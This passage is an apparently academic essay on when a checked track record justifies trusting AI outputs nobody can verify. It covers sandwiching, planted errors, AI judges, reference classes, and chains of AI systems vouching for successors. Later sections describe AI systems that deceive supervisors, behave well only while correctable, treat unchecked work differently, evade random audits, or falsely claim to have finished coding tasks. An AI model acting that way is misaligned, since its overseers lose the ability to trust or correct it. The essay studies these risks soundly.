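Researchers can also study how well people would judge hard outputs by using tasks whose answers are known but kept from the judges. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one source is tasks that experts can judge easily but other people can't, such as a diagnosis or a legal argument. Researchers can ask novices to supervise an AI system on these tasks, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and use the experts' verdicts to count how many errors the novices accept. This design is often called "sandwiching", because the system's ability lies between the novice's and the expert's. Bowman and colleagues tried a simple form in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People who could chat with an unreliable model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the model alone or people without it.

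The second source is research completed after the model's training data ends. An AI agent could take over a real project from its early notes, and researchers could compare its conclusions with what the project eventually found. Older models are useful here because more research has been published since their training ended. This test may be the closest available substitute for the laboratory's choice between research programmes, since the agent must make the same sort of judgement without knowing the outcome.

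The first substitute needs scarce expert labels, and the second needs finished projects, whose supply is small and shrinks with every new model. Published projects are also a biased sample, because people mostly write up work that produced results. Somebody has established an answer to every task in either set, so good results show that a method of supervision works when the supervisor knows less than an available expert, but not that it works when there is no expert.

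Planting errors is a substitute that takes less work. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team hide mistakes in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them with AI help. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors and also find 20 that nobody planted. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 25 real errors and 5 remain. Even if that assumption is wrong, planted errors can reveal a kind of mistake that reviewers tend to miss. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, researchers removed a fact from medical notes, and eight designs of AI judge could barely distinguish the shortened notes from the intact ones. The judges did well at spotting facts that researchers had added or altered, so a team that planted only invented facts would have concluded that the judges were good.

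### Waiting for the answer

Some outputs that nobody can check today will become checkable, such as forecasts and proofs in fields that Lean doesn't yet cover. Evaluators can store each output with its date and the system's stated confidence, then check it once the answer is known. This is easy where outcomes are already routinely recorded. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention a calculator of surgical risk based on 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. The hospitals recorded whether each patient died or had complications, so the calculator's developers could compare every prediction with what happened.

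Waiting creates its own selection bias, because some answers arrive sooner than others. Suppose a system predicts that each of 100 events will happen within ten years, and half of them do, spread evenly over the decade. After two years, ten predictions have come true and none can have failed, because the other events still have eight years left. The record then contains ten successes and no failures, even though the system is right only half the time. Counting only predictions whose deadline has passed avoids this bias, but the company must then wait ten years.

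A laboratory that stores the advice of a 2026 model and checks it in 2031 will learn how good that model was, but by then nobody will be using it, and newer models may make different mistakes. If the advice was about which of two programmes to pursue, waiting will never settle whether it was right, because only one of them will go ahead.

Later research can also settle whether old outputs were correct, though Bowkis and colleagues note that this works much better in some fields than in others. Physicists can test most hypotheses directly, while psychologists often can't. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published its attempt to repeat 100 published psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the originals and 36% of the repetitions. The originals had passed expert review, and their flaws stayed in the literature until somebody organised a large and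 expensive check.

### Looking for contradictions

Contradictions expose errors outside chess too, even when nobody knows the right answer. The researchers who tested Leela this way found similar faults in other systems. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then get worse, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

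Contradictions give a lower limit on the number of errors. Suppose the company rephrases each of its 100 hard questions and finds that the system gives incompatible answers to 30 of them. Then at least 30 of the 200 answers, or 15%, are wrong. If the original answers are no better than the rephrased ones, at most about 85 of the original 100 are right. With the 858 right answers estimated for the easy and medium classes, the upper limit on overall accuracy falls from 95.8% to 94.3%. The lower limit stays at 85.8%, because consistent answers can also be wrong. This is a small gain, but random audits gave no information about whether the hard answers were right.

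Asking a question twice takes little effort, but finding pairs of questions whose answers have to agree is harder. The laboratory could list its two research programmes in the opposite order and see whether the agent's answer changes. If the programmes are about equally good, though, a changed answer may show only that the choice is close.

Consistency is much weaker evidence that a system is right. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer measures the model's internal state, not the truth. An error the model learned in training will appear in every answer. Developers could also remove the signal by accident, because a model trained to answer consistently will contradict itself less often whether or not its answers improve.

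### AI systems that check AI systems

An AI checker can read every output, including those too long or too technical for people to check. But somebody has to know whether the checker is reliable, and if nobody can judge an output, nobody can directly judge the checker's verdict on it.

Philosophers call a similar problem bootstrapping. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. She then reasons that since the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, the gauge was right this time. After repeating this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked into the tank. Stewart Cohen gives a parallel case about colour vision in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002). A person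 concludes that a table is red because it looks red, then counts the match as a success for his eyesight.

Vogel and Cohen use these cases against theories on which a reliable source can give people knowledge even if they have no evidence that it is reliable. If Roxanne knows the tank is full each time, it is hard to say which step in her reasoning is mistaken, yet she hasn't tested the gauge. Some philosophers, such as James Van Cleve, reply that requiring independent proof of a source before trusting it would be worse, because we would need another source for that proof and then proof of that source, so we could never know anything.

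Roxanne's test is flawed however that dispute is settled, because she would have concluded that the gauge was accurate even if it had been stuck on "full". A company that asks a model whether its own answers are right, and counts each "yes" as a confirmed success, makes the same mistake to the extent that the model would say "yes" even when its answers were wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues report that models often do worse after trying to correct their own reasoning, and that apparent improvements disappear without outside feedback.

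A different model used as a judge may make the same mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of an AI system that advises on children's medical care. The AI judges agreed with each other more than with physicians, and a panel of several models matched the physicians no better than the best single judge. When the judges graded answers pass or fail, they passed between 89% and 100% of those that physicians considered unsafe. If the developers had tested the judges by how often they agreed with each other, they would have thought them reliable. The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as its ability. In an audit of three commercial systems that write medical notes, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

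In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, such checks form a chain in which each agent helps to assess its successor. The hope is that each agent is only slightly less capable than its successor. But if each assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only about 60%. A chain could also look better than it is, because an agent may miss a fault that it shares with its successor.

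AI checkers can do work that might count against the system, just as Roxanne could have discovered a broken gauge by driving until the car stopped. The most useful checkers try to find errors and have to show them to a person. A mathematician may be unable to follow a 300-page proof, but if a checker points out that line 214 divides by a number that could be zero, she can confirm that in a minute. She hardly needs to trust the checker, because she can see the error herself. OSVerify's reports on OpenAI's preprints worked this way, and experts confirmed the mistakes that the tool found.

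Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more formal version in 2018, in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge and each tries to expose the other's errors. Ideally, the judge has to assess only the one step on which the two systems end up disagreeing. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, doubt that this is enough for safety assessments. Experts may disagree about that step too, and debate was designed for arguments in which each step follows from the last, not for combining uncertain findings.

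A check that finds no errors is harder to interpret, because it is informative only if the checker would probably have found an error had there been one. Researchers can estimate this by testing the checker on outputs with known or planted errors, though these may be easier to find than the errors in unchecked outputs. A checker asked to find faults in the agent's research advice to the laboratory might show that the agent had misread a budget or ignored a failed pilot study, and the scientists could confirm either in the files. If it found no such fault, they would still not know whether the agent had chosen the better programme.

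## When does a checked record justify trusting an output nobody can check?

After the laboratory has run every check it can on its agent's advice, the best remaining reason to follow that advice is that the agent has nearly always been right before. Many people trust AI work on much less evidence. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that helps researchers review scientific literature. After a short session with it, 22 of 63 participants rated their trust in its unchecked summaries and reports at 4 or 5 out of 5. None of them had completed a review with it, so they had hardly any record to go on.

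The laboratory's argument is better than that, and we can write it out in premises:

1. The system was right in nearly all the cases that people checked.
2. The new output comes from the same process and resembles those cases in what matters for being right.
3. Given what people know about an output, whether they checked it does not depend on whether it is right.

Therefore the new output is probably right.

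False acceptances can undermine the first premise, but we assume here that every verdict was correct. The second premise, about resemblance, lets us apply the system's success rate to a new output. It may be false if engineers check a random half of the easy answers and use the result to predict a hard one. The third premise, about selection, is the missing-at-random assumption, which fails if, among similar answers, the engineers tend to skip the wrong ones. People need this premise because they usually know only a few things about an output, such as its subject and length. If they knew everything that affects whether it is right, they could compare it with checked outputs that matched it in all those respects, and would not need the premise.

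The argument doesn't require anyone to understand how the system works. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends this feature under the name of computational reliabilism. On this view, people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output because of evidence from outside the algorithm, such as accuracy measures, formal methods and the competence of the experts who built it. The paper's example is an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. Someone who could inspect all its workings might feel entitled to believe its verdicts, but the outside evidence would show that it is unreliable.

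However, the same theory sets a demanding standard for reliability. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts a process as reliable if it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it for a task. If the laboratory uses its agent to choose research programmes, those choices are among the cases. The agent's record of working code is then evidence about a different task, unless the resemblance premise connects the two.

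### One output, many success rates

The agent's recommendation belongs to several classes at once. It is one of the agent's outputs, an answer about biology, and a recommendation. Suppose the laboratory looks up the agent's record in each class.

| Class of output | Checked | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |
| Answers about biology | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Recommendations of any kind | 20 | 12 | 60% |
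| Recommendations about which research programme to fund | 0 | – | unknown |

Every rate in the table correctly summarizes the record, but the rates support very different levels of trust in the new recommendation. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, which John Venn described in 1866. People estimate the probability of a single event from how often similar events have happened, but any event is similar to many others in different ways.

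Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as the frequency of an event within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the other main theories. For example, some philosophers define probability as a person's degree of belief. If their theory includes rules for how evidence should constrain that belief, the rules have to specify which class the evidence should come from. A theory without such rules avoids the problem, but it gives nobody a reason to act on the resulting number.

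Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes this objection to Jonathan Fuller's suggestion that doctors should treat the probability of an outcome for a single patient as a degree of belief. Devanesan replies that this doesn't solve the real problem, which is deciding which objective facts should determine how strong that belief is.

Hájek thinks that part of the problem disappears if we treat every probability as conditional. On this view, the recommendation has no unconditional probability of being right, only a probability given that it is one of the agent's outputs, or given that it is a recommendation. The 97%, 90% and 60% do not conflict, because each is conditional on something different. But he concedes that people still have to choose which of these probabilities to act on.

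A common rule is to use the narrowest class of outputs for which there is enough data. Narrower classes resemble the new output more closely but contain fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the new output itself. With 12 of 20 recommendations right, the true success rate for recommendations could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

More checking can settle some of these disputes. Suppose the agent is right in 90% of its answers about biology and 99% of its long answers. To decide how far to trust a long answer about biology, the laboratory can check fifty of them and use the share that are right. It can't do this for the choice between research programmes, because nobody can check any output of that kind. Anyone who uses a rate from another class has to argue that the difference between the classes doesn't matter.

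Some differences between checked and unchecked outputs, such as the day of the week they were produced, clearly don't affect their reliability. Differences in subject, number of steps, available information or the kind of training the system had for similar tasks might. Whether people can check an output is harder to classify. Being uncheckable doesn't by itself make an output wrong. If the only specialist who understands a proof retires, nobody can check the proof, but its steps are as sound as before. However, people may be unable to check an output because the deciding facts are missing, and the system would need those facts too.

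Training may create a more direct connection between whether people can check a language model's answer and whether that answer is right. Developers train the model partly by rewarding answers that pass a check, so what people could check influenced what it learned. A calculator has no such connection, because it follows the same rules for every number, including in twelve-digit multiplications that nobody checks by hand. Its designers' inability to do such sums in their heads did not affect those rules.

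### Two systems with the same record

Suppose two systems are each right 97% of the time on outputs that people can check, and each has a record of 970 correct out of 1,000 checked. On outputs nobody can check, one is also right 97% of the time, but the other is right only half the time. People who have only the record can't tell which system they have.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The record is equally probable under both, so the odds stay where they were. The probability that an uncheckable output is right therefore depends on how likely people thought the even system was before they saw the record:

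| Initial probability that the system is even | Probability that an uncheckable output is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 87.6% |
| 50% | 73.5% |
| 20% | 59.4% |

Each figure is an average of 97% and 50%, weighted by the probabilities of the two systems.

The record is still useful because it rules out systems that are bad at everything. Suppose we add a third system that is right only half the time on all outputs, and consider the three systems equally likely. Before any checks, the probability that an uncheckable output is right would be 65.7%. A record of 970 successes in 1,000 all but eliminates the third system and raises the probability to 73.5%, but more successes of the same kind would add almost nothing.

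A reasonable objection is that one can invent a patchy rival to any hypothesis, such as that bread stops being nourishing when no scientist is studying it. Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if people examined it before some future date and found it green, or if they did not examine it by then and it is blue. Every emerald that people have examined is both green and grue, yet nobody expects the unexamined ones to be blue. If patchy hypotheses always deserved as much weight as uniform ones, nobody could learn from experience.

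The objection fails if a known process would produce the patchy system. Nothing about baking would make bread behave differently for scientists, but training that rewards only checked outputs could well improve a model on those outputs and not on others. How seriously to take the possibility of a patchy system therefore depends on how developers trained the model and how well skill carries over from checked outputs to unchecked ones. The evidence on carry-over is mixed.

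Later checks can distinguish the two systems. Suppose that 50 outputs nobody could check at the time become checkable a year later. The even system would have got about 48 right and the patchy one about 25, so a count of 47 would almost rule out the patchy system. A sceptic could then propose a third system, which is accurate on everything that people will ever be able to check and poor on the rest. No later check could refute that proposal, but the sceptic would need to explain why the system's accuracy drops exactly where checking becomes impossible.

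### Experts, and tasks that are easy for the system

People rely on experts whose work they can't check. A patient can't judge a surgeon's plan, and most people who use a mathematical result couldn't follow its proof. If trust required checking, people would be justified in believing very little. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people can rationally defer to an AI system, as they do to human experts, if it is demonstrably reliable, suited to the subject and transparent about its limitations. They are justified in withholding trust if its training data are opaque, its record is poor or its biases keep recurring.

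This is a good reply to the claim that people should never rely on what they can't check themselves. But the patient's trust in the surgeon depends on other people who can check. Colleagues see the operations and the hospital records which patients die, whereas nobody can check the outputs at issue here.

Human experts also have a mixed record on judgements that nobody can soon check. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had disagreed for years about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop real skill where their surroundings are regular and they get feedback, as in chess or firefighting. They were much more doubtful about long-term political forecasts, and warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The laboratory's own scientists may therefore have little proven skill in choosing research programmes, and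 it would be unfair to reject the agent for lacking a record that they also lack.

Human advisers may still have an advantage. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that a trustworthy source should be competent, respond to the needs and weaknesses of the people who depend on it, and recognise the limits of its own reliability. A source that is right on average can still miss those limits in a particular case, and somebody asking a single question depends on that case alone. A scientist who admits that she is guessing is more useful than an agent that answers every question with the same fluency.

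*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) adds that even an AI system that could perfectly verify its own outputs would not provide accountability, because in high-stakes work somebody has to understand the content and accept responsibility for using it. This is a reason to keep a person involved, but it has no bearing on whether the output is right.

Another reply is that how hard a task is for the system matters more than how hard the output is for us to check. A seven-year-old can't check an accountant's long division, but the accountant finds it routine and seldom gets it wrong. We could therefore choose the reference class by how hard a task is for the system, which would group long but routine derivations with its easy outputs.

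The laboratory would need some way to measure that difficulty for an output it can't check, such as the agent's stated confidence. Suppose that when the agent reports 95% confidence, its checked answers are right 95% of the time. If it reports 95% confidence in its choice of research programme, the laboratory might conclude that the choice was easy for it. But this assumes that the agent's confidence is as accurate on research programmes as on the tasks where people could test it, which is the resemblance premise again. The assumption may be easier to defend for confidence than for accuracy, because a system that is bad at a task could still accurately report low confidence. The patchy system, however, could report just as much confidence in its uncheckable answers as in the others.

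### Trust in small steps

People could also extend their trust gradually. They would check a system slightly more capable than the last one they trusted, use it to check the next, and so on until the systems were doing work far beyond what people could check. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has defended a version of this plan for research on making AI safe.

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer responds to a worry he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out", that people who can't do a kind of research themselves may reward an AI system for repeating their mistakes. He proposes grading how the system investigates a question, such as how it responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties, instead of whether graders agree with its conclusion. He compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who can help guide a stone in the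 right direction but do not place it on the target. He suggests using questions on which graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, and avoiding ones like whether guns should be legal.

Clymer separates the system's ability from its honesty. He assumes ability will eventually carry over from easily graded tasks to hard-to-grade ones, because systems whose ability did not carry over would not yet be catastrophically dangerous. The remaining question is whether a system that knows the answer will report it. It might instead tell a politician what the prevailing ideology favours, since such an answer would also have pleased its graders.

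In the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans to have AI systems make AI safe, illustrated the problem for Clymer with a hypothetical case. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, wants an AI system to tell it whether its own forecasts about AI are groundless. It can train the system only on its own material, and whenever it holds an essay contest about its mistakes, the judges give the prize to somebody who says the risk from AI is even smaller than they thought. Yudkowsky asked how the foundation could get from those judgements to a system with better views than its own.

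Clymer answered with an example in which developers first build a system that faithfully imitates what a top researcher would do in three months. That system builds one that imitates six months of work, which builds one for twelve months, and so on. Seven doublings would reach 32 years. Each new system differs only slightly from the one that built it, so its builder mostly has to make sure that it isn't pretending to be trustworthy. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer agreed that the people at the start couldn't control the systems at the end, but said that trust could pass along the chain without control.

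Another commenter objected that several systems working for three months can't always replace one that works for six, because some reasoning has to happen in sequence, and said that a group called Ought had tried roughly this with people and failed. Clymer replied that the example was only an illustration. He expects developers to train the first systems mainly on artificial tasks with known answers, and to add some human oversight, perhaps with AI help, at the end. But that version requires skill to carry over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones at the first step, so it still needs the resemblance premise even if the later steps are small.

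Clymer admits that errors might compound along the chain if nobody looked for them. He hopes that a varied population of systems would fail in different ways and detect each other's failures, but they may not detect the failures they share. Suppose each new system makes new errors on 2% of tasks, and its checkers repair half of these but miss the other half because they make the same mistakes. Every inspection ends with no known errors, but after ten steps the latest system is wrong on about 10% of tasks.

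The outcome changes if later systems can also recognise inherited mistakes. If each one corrected a fifth of them while adding the same 1%, errors would level off at 5% of tasks. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls a favourable version of this the "Basin of Good Deference". If the first systems that people defer to are well-intentioned, wise and competent enough, each generation would make the next one better on all three counts, so the first need not be perfect. The post expresses fair confidence that something like this exists, but uncertainty about how hard it would be to get there. It also notes that making later deference go well is itself a task whose results people can't check effectively.

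Redwood Research recommends deferring to systems that are no more capable than the best human experts, because people can oversee these more easily and they are less likely to be deceptive. It also allows for deferring on some tasks before others, so people could, for example, keep making strategic decisions. This makes the first steps safer, because the early systems' work is closer to what people can judge. But we can't infer from this what happens to shared mistakes many steps later.

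Clymer's critics also doubt that people could judge even the early steps. One commenter worried about "slop", meaning subtly bad work that is hard to distinguish from good work, and said that finding mistakes in AI-written mathematics can take longer than doing the mathematics oneself. Clymer proposes testing the systems by withholding everything written after 2020 and asking them to rediscover later results. A critic replied that a system might recognise which research people already know how to grade, and that hiding enough knowledge to prevent this could cripple it.

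### Behaviour when nobody can check

The difference between the even system and the patchy one could also come from the system's behaviour. Holden Karnofsky raised this concern in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He compares AI systems with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals were caught using drugs. An investigation more than five years after his last win found that he had used them throughout his career. If developers change a model's training and then see less deception, the model may have become more honest or better at hiding its deception, and their observations would be the same in both cases.

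Karnofsky's other main comparison is with King Lear, who divides his kingdom between two daughters who flatter him until they have power over him. A system might likewise behave well for as long as people can correct it or switch it off, and differently once they can't, so an inspector may find no slip in its earlier behaviour. Nobody can safely test for this by giving the system a real chance to disempower people.

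Machines can be made to behave differently under test. Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators discovered this because they could measure the cars in ordinary driving and work out what the software did. Both methods may be unavailable for an advanced AI system. People deliberately programmed the cars to cheat, so the scandal is not evidence that training an AI system will produce similar behavior by accident.

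When Karnofsky wrote, few AI systems deceived their supervisors, and he compared studying the problem to doing medical research only on mice. Better examples exist now, such as models that claim to have finished impossible coding tasks. Those false claims show that models sometimes misreport their work, but not that they wait to do so until they think nobody can check.

Random audits deter a system that can't predict which outputs people will check. Karnofsky thinks a system that is honest only when it might get caught could still be useful if people audited enough of its work. But a random audit hides only which outputs will be drawn. A capable system could still work out that nobody would be able to judge its choice of research programme, even if it were drawn. The selection premise would then fail in a way that neither reweighting nor a larger sample could fix.

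Karnofsky ends with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, without references, using only the interviews and trial tasks the child can invent. Some applicants want to help, some only want to please the child, and some want the money. All three kinds would try to do well in the trial, so a good result is weak evidence of which kind the child has hired.

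Clymer accepts much of this. He says that his plan fails if the systems are seriously misaligned from the start, for example because they are faking good intentions, and that ruling this out is the main work left for human researchers. In the comment thread, a critic argued that if developers find such thoughts in a model and train against them, they will mostly teach the model to hide them. Others replied that developers could use the thoughts only as a reason to reject the model and train a new one differently. That would put less pressure on the model to hide them, although repeated rejection could eventually select for models that hide them well.

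### What a justified case would need

The argument from track record needs more than additional checked successes. The record should come from random samples, with failures and unjudgeable outputs included, so that the selection premise holds for the kinds of output that people can check. The resemblance premise needs separate evidence, and the most useful evidence would come from outputs near the limit of what people can check. If a system were right 97% of the time whether the outputs took an expert a minute, an hour, a week or a year to check, it would be fairly reasonable to expect similar accuracy just beyond that limit. If accuracy instead fell from 97% to 90% and then to 75% as checking took longer, the average for the whole record would be a poor guide to accuracy beyond the limit.

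People would also need some reason to think that the system doesn't treat uncheckable work differently. Knowing which tasks developers rewarded, and how, would help. So would tests that falsely tell the system that nobody can judge its output, since a drop in quality would reveal a system that works well only when it expects to be checked. These tests work only if the system believes what it is told.

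How strong the case has to be depends on what happens if the output is wrong. Let G be the gain from following correct advice and L the loss from following wrong advice, both compared with ignoring it. Following the advice is better on average if the probability p that it is right satisfies

p > L ÷ (L + G)

If the gain and loss are equal, p has to exceed 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, p has to exceed 90%. In the two-systems example, someone who thinks the even and patchy systems are equally likely puts p at 73.5%, which is enough in the first case but not in the second. To reach 90%, they would have to be about 85% sure that the system is the even one. If the loss is 999 times the gain, p has to exceed 99.9%, and being certain that the system is the even one would not be enough. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 random checks of outputs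 like the one in question, with no mistakes found.

These stakes depend on the alternative. The laboratory has to fund one of the two programmes, and its scientists will choose if the agent doesn't. Suppose the scientists would pick the better one 55% of the time. The agent does better on average if there is more than an 11% chance that it is the even system. That threshold is low, but it assumes that the patchy system's choices are no worse than a coin toss. If the patchy system's uncheckable advice favoured whatever was most persuasive, or served some other goal, it might be right only 30% of the time, and the threshold would rise to 37%.

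The laboratory can also lower the stakes by making its decision easier to reverse, for example by funding the recommended programme for one year and keeping a small team on the other. Keeping a person in charge helps less if that person approves whatever the agent suggests. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and notes that one can happen without the other. A director who approves advice she can't judge still makes the decision but relies completely on the agent.

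An AI developer deciding whether to let one system certify the safety of the next faces much higher stakes, because some mistakes there could be irreversible. A 97% record on checkable work, with good reasons to expect similar accuracy elsewhere, would be enough for many business decisions but nowhere near enough for this one. Refusing to rely on the system can also be dangerous, for instance if a less careful competitor is close behind. Redwood Research thinks that deferring to AI systems in a hurry would be hugely risky and that getting more time would be much better, but that if developers can't get more time, deferring in a hurry is probably their best option. That judgement is about how bad the alternatives are and gives no extra reason to think the system's answers are right.
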